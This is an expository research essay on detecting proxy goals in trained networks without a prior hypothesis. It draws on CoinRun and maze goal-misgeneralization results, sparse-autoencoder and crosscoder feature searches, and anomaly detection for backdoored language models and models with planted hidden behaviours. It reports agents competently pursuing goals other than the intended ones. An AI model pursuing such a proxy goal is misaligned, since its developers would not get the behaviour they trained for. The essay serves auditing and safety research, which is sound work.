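# Finding an Unknown Proxy Goal in a Neural Network Without a Prior Guess

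## What a proxy goal is and why it is hard to see

A proxy goal is a goal that coincided with the intended one while a neural network was in training but differs from it in other situations. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. People choose the reward but not the goal the agent learns, and where two goals would have earned the same reward, the agent may have learned either. If the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, researchers call the result goal misgeneralization. An agent that loses its skills in unfamiliar surroundings is a different case, and usually a less worrying one, because it can do less harm.

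Researchers have located goals inside trained networks, but mostly goals they already knew about. Finding one without a prior guess is harder. The reasons are easiest to see in a network trained on a small video game, where the proxy goal is now well understood.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of how well game-playing agents perform on unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and a single coin sits at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, and the level ends when the character collects it, dies, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

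Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The team then put the coin in a random accessible spot and tested the trained agents without further learning. The agents still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but they ran straight to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

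Counting coins understates the failure, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player that could not see the coin would miss it, and found that their agent missed it only somewhat less often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that picked at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. They thought it plausible that the trained agent scored the extra 3.63 percentage points because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and they watched the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. (The two teams used different baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable.) Someone who saw only the 59% might have taken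 the agent for a mediocre coin collector, but the comparison with the blind baseline shows that it was competently doing something else.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the test.

### Why the reward could not tell the two goals apart

Let R be the intended reward, which pays when the agent first touches the coin, and let R′ pay the same amount when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. In the training levels these are the same event. Every run of play therefore scores exactly as much under R′ as under R. The learning algorithm works only from what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received, so if someone had secretly swapped R for R′ at the start, every update to the network would have come out the same. Armstrong and colleagues write the situation as follows, with π for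 the agent's behaviour, E for the training levels and E′ for the new ones:

$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

Here π with a superscript is the behaviour that earns the most of the reward in the superscript. The agent acts like both an ideal coin-seeker and an ideal end-seeker on the training levels, because the two act alike there, but it acts only like the end-seeker on the new levels.

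Something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and learning algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy rests on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. Running right is a very simple strategy that does not require recognising a coin.

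More testing of the same kind therefore doesn't help, because the agent would score almost perfectly even on a million new levels with the coin at the end. The same problem occurs outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that is trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code that the engineer would misjudge.

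Proxy goals can arise even when the two rewards don't match perfectly in training, so searching the training environment for perfect coincidences would not find them all. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agents still used location as a proxy until that region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in a grid game where an agent gains reward for apples, loses reward when monsters attack, and can pick up shields for protection. The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were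 gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward and it had eaten enough apples in training to learn the difference in principle.

### The forms a proxy can take

The CoinRun proxy is a habit of action, moving right. A destination, such as the tall wall at the end of every level, would explain the moved-coin test equally well. Langosco and colleagues told the two apart by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" fits the behaviour better than "go to the wall". Language models can learn such habits too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded with "What's 6?" before answering.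 It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first.

A proxy can also come from an ambiguous cue in what the agent observes. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem, following colour over shape, 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way). This result doesn't give a general rule for predicting the proxy in advance, because Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The results presumably differed because the networks and objects did.

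Brown and Young also trained most of their agents in two stages with a different target in each, and the agents often still preferred features of the first target after the second stage. A network's proxy goal may therefore come from an earlier phase of training that its developers no longer think about. The preferences were orderly, which is encouraging because a search would have little to find without some such order. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training required the preferences to be this orderly.

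A proxy goal can also be an instrumental step, something worth doing only because it leads to the reward. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with locked chests and keys, where opening a chest was the only source of reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was most of the task. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless, and it occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

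### What is inside an agent

Everything so far concerns behaviour. To look for a goal inside the network, one needs a few terms for its parts.

The policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions. It takes in an observation, here an image of the game, and outputs a probability for each possible move. Many agents also have a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the current state. During training, the algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the value function predicted. In the CoinRun agents, the policy and the value function share most of one network and branch apart near the end.

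An agent's value function and policy can have different proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels drove the prediction also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. In the permeable-wall test, the predicted value peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent through it. The agent therefore had two proxies, a place for its value function and a direction for its policy, so a description of its goal has to specify which of the two it refers to.

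A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those computed by earlier layers. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained has 15 layers of the kind used for images, and about 3.5 million adjustable parameters. Roughly halfway through, it represents each image as 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations.

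Most of these numbers do not stand for any one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of efforts to reverse-engineer networks, reports that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of activations, that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the presence of a coin.

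If a feature goes up when a coin appears, that shows only a correlation, since the network might compute the feature without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing an activation or a weight and checking whether the output changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat intervention as what separates making causal claims about a network from describing it. They also argue for studying a network's internals because two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one of them by a shortcut that will fail later.

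It is less certain that a network always contains a representation of its proxy goal. Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour, as a task the model can be viewed as solving, and state that it need not be represented internally. For example, an agent that heads for cheese must register where the cheese is, but one that just moves right may contain nothing that represents the right-hand end.

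### The problem of hindsight

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is still one of the fullest accounts of a goal inside a network like the cheese-seeking maze agent. When the cheese is away from its training position, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers looked at images of the agent's activations with the cheese in different places and identified 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese.

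They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values the network had computed for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. In another experiment, they set one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive number, and the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze as though the cheese were there.

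This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese and acts on it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have discovered the agent's goals this way, because nearly every step relied on already knowing them. The team knew from the earlier work that the agent was drawn to both the cheese and the corner. They studied the fork because the paths to those two places divide there. They recognised the 11 channels because they were moving the cheese and watching for something that moved with it. They also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it, which only someone who suspected the cheese mattered would do.

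The 11 channels also track the intended goal, the cheese. Mini and colleagues built a vector for the proxy, the corner, in the same way, by comparing a maze with a copy whose top-right point was higher up. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. So even when the proxy was already known, it was harder to isolate than the cheese.

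*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of work on networks. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the parts of a network and try to identify their roles. In concept-based work, they start with a role they have named, such as "tracks the cheese", and look for the parts that perform it. Most successes in locating goals come from concept-based work, which depends on naming the right role. This is easy in a maze, where an agent has few possible goals besides reaching the cheese or a particular location. It is harder in a language model trained on billions of sentences, because there is no similarly short list of possible goals.

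The same dependence appears in the mathematics. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by asking whether a stretch of behaviour τ looks more like the work of a goal-seeker than like that of a fixed, unoptimized rule. The goal-seeking side of the comparison is a sum over possible reward functions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here η(R) is the prior weight on each reward function R, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the behaviour τ if the agent were pursuing R. Bayes' rule then gives the most likely goal. But the sum runs over a list that someone has to write, and a proxy left off the list gets no weight, however well it fits the behaviour. In the small grid world where the team tested the method, the list had one entry for each square the agent could reach. They concede that for large environments a useful list of objectives is hard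 to define and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Researchers can avoid hindsight by planting a behaviour in a model and giving the model to an investigator who has not been told what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, includes a similar check on individual tools, in which a grader reads a tool's output and decides whether it would have helped an auditor with no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour. Even when the investigator doesn't know the behaviour, the people who planted it still chose something they could describe. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that planted behaviours come from narrow extra training, that results can vary a good deal with how that training was done, and that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on them would also succeed on behaviours that arose without being planted.

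## What it means to search without a hypothesis

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where the researcher gives the method a concept to act on from tasks where the researcher supplies only a question and the method returns a concept. A hypothesis-free search for a model's goal is the second kind of task. It takes a target model (the network whose goal someone is seeking) and returns candidate objectives, without having been given one to test. A candidate objective is a statement, in words or as a reward function, of what the model may be pursuing.

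A search without a hypothesis should be able to return a different goal when the same procedure is run unchanged on another network. The subtraction used to find the "cheese vector" in the maze study fails this test because it could only produce a direction for cheese.

Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. By this definition, a wall could count as unknown in CoinRun, although everyone who worked on CoinRun knew what a wall was.

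The search is also limited to a set of possible answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour discovery as an algorithm that takes a model, a budget of queries and a family of hypotheses. Each hypothesis states that the model lacks some behaviour, for example that its summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. The algorithm returns the hypotheses that the model's answers contradict. Someone still has to choose the family, just as someone has to list the reward functions before using Bayes' rule to pick one. The search is "hypothesis-free" only in the sense that nobody chooses in advance which members of the family it returns.

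### Probing, testing and anomaly detection

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict whether a named concept is present. To train a probe for coins, they must first label examples as "coin" or "no coin". The probe can then show that the activations contain information about coins, but it can't identify the end of the level as an alternative goal.

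This difference affects how one should judge a tool. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One evaluation that Peng and colleagues review used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues reply that every task involved a concept somebody had already named, and that classifiers using activations directly can't list concepts nobody has named. The reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders are good at finding unknown goals.

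Testing a known suspicion also requires a candidate goal from the start. The permeable wall in CoinRun could be used to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall", but it could not have revealed a third objective. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might also explain what their agents did.

Anomaly detection is closer to a search without a hypothesis, because it requires no named concept. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts a diamond will stay in a vault. The approach is to find the normal reason for such predictions on trusted data, then check whether that reason still applies to each new input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a version of this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They change the network's weights slightly, many times, and record how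 its error on a new input changes. If this error doesn't rise and fall with the errors on a small trusted set, the network is probably handling the new input by a different mechanism.

In language models with backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a planted behaviour), their score separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, at 0.98 or more on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Other detectors have been less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks.

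Even a perfect detector would only flag an input, and someone would still have to explain it. It might also fail to flag a proxy goal. When the CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin, it is presumably using the same mechanism it used on every training level. If the training levels are the trusted set, that mechanism counts as normal even though the level is unusual.

### Four stages, and the guesses inside them

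Every hypothesis-free search has four stages. Researchers first choose a set of items to search, such as features, training examples, game levels or sentences. They then choose a statistic to score and rank the items. Next, a person or a language model describes the top items in words, and these descriptions become candidate objectives. The last stage is confirmation, in which researchers test the candidates on new evidence that could show them to be wrong.

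Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used all four steps to compare two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Their search space was a dictionary of 131,072 features learned from both models at once, with part of it reserved for features that only one model has. A language model described the features in words, and the researchers kept those whose descriptions sounded concerning, so some of the ranking came after the labelling. To confirm a feature's effect, they strengthened or weakened it and checked whether the model's answers changed. Adjusting one feature in Qwen made its answers more or less favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, but had almost no effect in Llama.

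Prior guesses enter at each stage of the search, beginning with the choice of where in the model to look. Jiralerspong and Bricken took activations from the models' middle layers, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that some representations spread across several layers. The choice of inputs also reflects a guess. The same review reports that sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have one. A researcher who chose general text could therefore rule out refusal as an answer without noticing.

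If the space consists of game levels, the guess is built into the program that generates them. A program that varies the obstacles, the scenery and the length of the level but always puts the coin at the end will never produce a proxy-distinguishing environment, a situation in which pursuing the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions.

Comparing two models gives a ranking that depends on the reference model, which is thought to lack the proxy goal. If the reference model has the same proxy goal, the comparison won't reveal it. Filtering for concerning descriptions adds another guess, since "right-hand edge of the level" would hardly have sounded concerning to anyone studying CoinRun.

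The labels also depend on the labelling model's own concepts. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that the labelling step described as about OpenAI in general. When they strengthened it, GPT-OSS-20B responded that it was ChatGPT.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that earlier work had led them to look for political features, but that they had not known about a feature that controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that a search without a hypothesis can find something unforeseen.

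### Why the search should find the goal, and why it might not

The case for hypothesis-free search rests on four premises:

1. The target model represents its goal inside.
2. The search space contains that representation.
3. The statistic ranks it near the top.
4. Whoever reads the top items recognises it.

If all four are true, the search will surface the goal. There is a serious objection to each.

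The CoinRun agent may have only a habit of moving right, with no goal represented inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more broadly that many different networks can realise the same goal, so no particular internal pattern marks it. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier failed to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned.

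I don't think that experiment settles much.

The networks were simple classifiers with no target to track, and their raw weights can differ greatly even when they compute the same thing. The maze study looked at activations instead and found channels that tracked the cheese. Even a habit must have a cause, because something in the network makes "right" more likely than "left", and a search over the causes of actions could find it. The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, in which something inside the network produces the pursuit but may not be a recognizable representation of a goal.

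A goal spread over many weights may not match any single item in the search space. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three directions, derived by a separate method, that make Llama act evil, act sycophantic or hallucinate. They compared each direction with every feature in their dictionary, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest matches scored 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. None of the three had its own feature in the dictionary, despite their clear effects on behaviour, so someone reading it one feature at a time would probably have missed them. Combining features worked better. A weighted average of several features transferred the sycophancy direction to Qwen and made that model sycophantic too.

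Dictionaries also leave out some of the information in a network's activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Ranking the features can't reveal a goal that is in the missing part. Searching over behaviour avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where in the network the goal is, but it works only if the generated situations lead the network to act on the goal.

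A goal can also be too rare to rank high. Many statistics rank items higher if they are often active or make a large average difference, and a goal that the model pursues only in unusual circumstances does neither. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dictionary three times from different random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but narrower ones about particular Chinese political narratives appeared in only two runs. Most of the features reserved for one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, so a rare goal would have to be picked out from many false leads. A goal that is always active can rank low too. The CoinRun proxy is at work on every level, so a statistic based on variation between levels would give it a low score.

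The reader may fail to recognise a goal even when it is at the top of the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a small network that learned clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. Readers also see meaning that isn't there. People shown examples that strongly activate an arbitrary direction can often find a plausible description of it, and annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on the dataset the examples came from. Language models make similar mistakes. When Madras and colleagues tested searches without statistical safeguards, the false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

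The argument requires all four premises to hold. If each independently held 80% of the time, the search would find the goal about 41% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is no proxy goal.

### Two agents that act alike

Suppose two agents make exactly the same moves on every CoinRun training level, but one seeks coins and the other seeks the end of the level.

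The two networks earn the same reward, so we can't distinguish them by score. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI agents, proposes computing another quantity from an agent's step-by-step behaviour that differs whenever the property of interest, here the goal, differs. This works for agents that reach the same score by different routes. These two networks take the same route, so the evidence has to come from new levels or from inside the networks.

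Moving the coin distinguishes the two goals, provided the agents still play competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two useful checks. The agent should still earn a high reward on levels where the goals coincide, and it should score well on the proxy goal on levels where they conflict. An agent that merely got lost would fail these checks.

A developer who has both agents can run them on thousands of random variations and look for levels where their moves differ, without thinking of moving the coin or knowing what either agent is after. Usually the developer has only one agent, and can't tell from watching it run to the right that another would have stopped. The main attraction of a reference model is that it provides a second agent for comparison.

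It is hard to tell the coin-seeker from the end-seeker by looking inside the networks. They must differ somewhere, because they act differently on the new levels, but a coin feature would not identify the coin-seeker, since the end-seeker might detect coins too. Labelling features using examples from training levels doesn't resolve this. The coin and the end wall appear together there, so features for each could have the same top examples. An intervention gives better evidence. If researchers change the coin's position in the network's internal representation and the agent changes course, that position affects its moves.

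An agent's behaviour after an intervention may also depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two internal models of the world that fit the same data but recommend different decisions after the environment changes, even though the agent is maximising the same quantity. An agent could thus seek coins, have learned that they are always at the right-hand end, and run past a coin placed elsewhere because it fails to register it. On the moved-coin levels, it would look just like an agent that seeks the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also notes limits to what past behaviour can reveal about decisions in new situations.

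### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists have moved from testing chosen genes to searching without a hypothesis about which genes matter. Early research on depression focused on genes that seemed biologically relevant. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review, reports more than 1,500 studies of over 200 such genes, with conflicting results. Researchers then turned to genome-wide association studies, which test very large numbers of common DNA variants, one by one, for a statistical link with a trait.

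The same four stages apply to a genome-wide scan. The genetic variants are the search space, the strength of each variant's link to the trait is the statistic, working out which gene a variant affects corresponds to labelling, and replication and experiment provide confirmation. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* (Fisher, 2025) describes a scan of 51,800 people who reported a dyslexia diagnosis and 1,087,070 who did not. The scan found 42 locations in the genome linked to dyslexia, which included none of the common variants that earlier small studies had reported.

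A high rank did not establish a cause, though. *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis* emphasises that these scans detect association, and that finding the variant responsible takes further analysis and experiments. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* reports strong evidence of causality for just 24 variants. Testing single candidates is still useful here. Pjevac, Bon and Dolžan (2026), in *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era*, fault the early studies for generating and testing hypotheses on the same data. They recommend targeted studies in which researchers start with hypotheses that independent evidence already supports and settle on them before collecting new data.

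The comparison with a genome scan makes the search for goals look better defined than it is. A geneticist knows the trait before starting and searches only for its cause, while someone looking for a proxy goal often doesn't know which behaviour needs explaining. The genome also provides a fixed list of positions to test, whereas the features in a dictionary depend on how researchers trained it.

Scans for common variants are also poorly suited to finding rare ones. Fisher describes how researchers discovered *FOXP2*, a gene whose disruption causes a severe speech disorder, by studying a single London family with 15 affected members across three generations. They used DNA markers to narrow the search to a region of chromosome 7, then found the gene with the help of an unrelated child who had similar difficulties and a break in the same region. Neither the unaffected relatives nor a panel of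 healthy controls had the family's mutation, so a ranking of common variants would not have included it. Similarly, a proxy goal that affects behavior only in rare circumstances may be easier to find by investigating one strange episode than by ranking everything the network does.

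## Searching sparse features of trained agents

Searching inside a network requires a list of items to search, and sparse autoencoders are a common way to produce one. They have mostly been used on language models, but several teams have now applied them to agents that play games or control robots.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

The simplest list would be the neurons, each of which produces one number in a layer's activations. This list is usually poor because a network tends to represent more things than a layer has neurons. According to the standard account, called superposition, the network represents each thing with its own direction in activation space and uses more directions than there are neurons, which causes some interference.

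Suppose a layer with two neurons tracks a coin, an enemy and a wall. It could use the direction (1, 0) for the coin, (−0.5, 0.87) for the enemy and (−0.5, −0.87) for the wall. The first neuron then responds to all three, and a value of −0.5 could mean an enemy or a wall. The two neurons together identify the object if only one is present. If all three appear at once, the directions cancel and the layer produces (0, 0), the same as for an empty screen. The arrangement therefore works only when few objects are present at a time, and a sparse autoencoder relies on that sparsity to recover the separate features.

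### How a sparse autoencoder works

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained autoencoders on three networks that control robot arms from camera images and a written instruction. The procedure is much the same for any network. An encoder takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and turns it into a longer list of m numbers:

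$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

W and b are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the sparse code. Nearly all of its entries are zero, and each of the others gives the strength of one feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,u_i$$

Here u_i is the direction of feature i, with length one, and b_dec is a constant offset that the decoder adds for every input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

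$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size m. For one of the robot networks, OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues used 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers, and picked λ so that about 50 features were on at a time. On one set of tasks, the reconstruction left out 19.5% of the variation in the activations, and 22.3% when the robot started from unfamiliar positions.

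Nothing in this training refers to the reward, the task or a suspected goal. To label a feature, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common. A label can be scored by how well it separates new inputs that activate the feature from inputs that don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report an average score of 0.72 out of 1 for one dictionary of about 32,000 features.

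A plausible label is weak evidence by itself, since earlier researchers got plausible labels from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. Ahmed and colleagues ran this control on an untrained copy of OpenVLA, and none of its features received a label that held up on new episodes. This suggests that strict labeling rules can screen out misleading labels.

### Ranking features by their relevance to a goal

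A dictionary of thousands of features is too long to read in full, and some features will look relevant by chance, so how they are ranked matters a great deal.

Firing rate, the share of inputs on which a feature is active, is the easiest statistic to compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a small network on 20,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 features to its last hidden layer. About 80% of the features were never active in 1,000 test games. DuPlessie treats features that are active on more than 10% or fewer than 0.1% of inputs as unlikely to be interpretable. These cut-offs save reading time, but they may discard a feature that represents the goal if it is always or very rarely active.

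Ranking by effect on the action output is closer to the purpose. Only one linear step separates the last hidden layer of the Ms. Pac-Man network from its scores for the nine joystick positions, so the contribution of feature i to the score of action a is exactly

$$f_i(x)\,(w_a \cdot u_i)$$

where w_a holds the output weights for that action. Feature 55, for example, is active on 1.05% of frames, when the character is travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the scores for continuing left and for turning up, and lowers the score for turning back. In earlier layers the later computation can change a feature's effect, so researchers have to estimate it from gradients (how much the output would change for a small change in the activation) or measure it by intervening.

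A third statistic is how much a feature changes shortly before a decisive action, such as a robot's gripper closing. Ahmed and colleagues recorded how long each feature had recently been on and how often it switched on and off, then trained a simple model on these measurements to predict when a run would fail. The model's score is a weighted sum, so they could split it exactly into one contribution per feature. In one failed attempt, the features for "closing the gripper next" were on, but no feature for "bowl grasped" ever came on. When they used only whether each feature was on at that moment, detection fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another, where 0.5 is chance.

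This ranking needs examples of both success and failure. To look for a proxy goal, a researcher could instead compare runs where the agent earned the intended reward with runs where it competently did something else, but would first need an environment where the agent sometimes does something else competently.

### Detecting an object and pursuing it

Non-negative matrix factorization, a related decomposition, found a coin detector in a CoinRun agent, yet the agent ignored coins that had been moved. A feature can activate strongly near an object whether the agent seeks the object, avoids it, or recognises it but ignores it.

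Clamping separates these cases better. Researchers hold one feature at a high value while the agent runs and check whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts. Ahmed and colleagues clamped OpenVLA's features for 14 movements, one at a time. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features by the same multiple, or pushing along random directions, made little difference.

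In the same test on a second robot network, π0.5, clamping a feature that was active just before the arm moved in the +x direction unexpectedly made that movement rarer. The share of steps along +x fell from 36% to 6%, whereas it was 48% when random features were clamped. Classifiers trained directly on labelled movements also pointed the wrong way, so the dictionary was not at fault. Most of the features that aligned best with causing +x movement were labelled "−x", with such poor precision that the naming rule would have discarded them. Clamping one of these raised the share of +x steps to 100%, and the robot stopped completing its task. A search that discards badly labelled features before testing for effects could discard the features that cause the behaviour.

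Even if clamping a feature steers the agent, the feature may only trigger a movement. The evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal is stronger if it finds its way around obstacles to a particular place and changes its route when that place moves. If the agent keeps pressing "right" into a wall, the feature probably controls an action rather than a destination.

### What searches of trained agents have found

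Most studies of agents have matched features to concepts the researchers already had. Ahmed and colleagues did this deliberately. They fixed a list of concepts before examining any activations, and named a feature only if a listed concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. Across three sets of tasks, 15 to 31 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features kept a name for a decision at unfamiliar starting positions, and 13 to 28 kept a name for a state of the robot. Any feature for an unforeseen goal would be among those left unnamed. A language model that diagnosed failures from the named features identified the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, which the team attributes to task stages that the list did not cover.

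The Game of Hidden Rules is a cleaner test because the experimenters know what the agent must work out. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to sort nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent learns only whether each move was accepted. The two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket, so a good agent tries one rule and switches after a rejection. The trained agent did this with its weights frozen.

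Tan and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's loss that rewards codes that predict the agent's action scores. They then compared the features with eight known concepts (four shapes and four buckets). Features that were at least 80% precise covered 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and all of those involving a given bucket. The second figure overstates how well the features identify buckets, because a decision counts as covered if any feature in a group is on. When a group for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time.

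The team also examined some features directly. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between two rules. This comes closer to identifying a strategy from the network itself, although the team had already predicted this strategy. They did not intervene on any feature, so it is unknown whether the features influence the agent's actions.

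Results from other games are mixed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a dictionary of features, such as "the agent will move right next", learned from an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. But single channels of the network identified the next move better than the dictionary features did, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later found that many of this network's channels directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction. The neurons of a small agent may therefore not mix concepts at all, so it is worth looking at them before training a dictionary.

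*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of game trajectories to bring out features related to the agent's plans, and interpreted those features mostly by inspection. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used chess and Othello models to grade dictionaries against known properties of the board. It took activations from layers where simple classifiers could already read off such properties, so those layers are less likely to reveal unexpected features.

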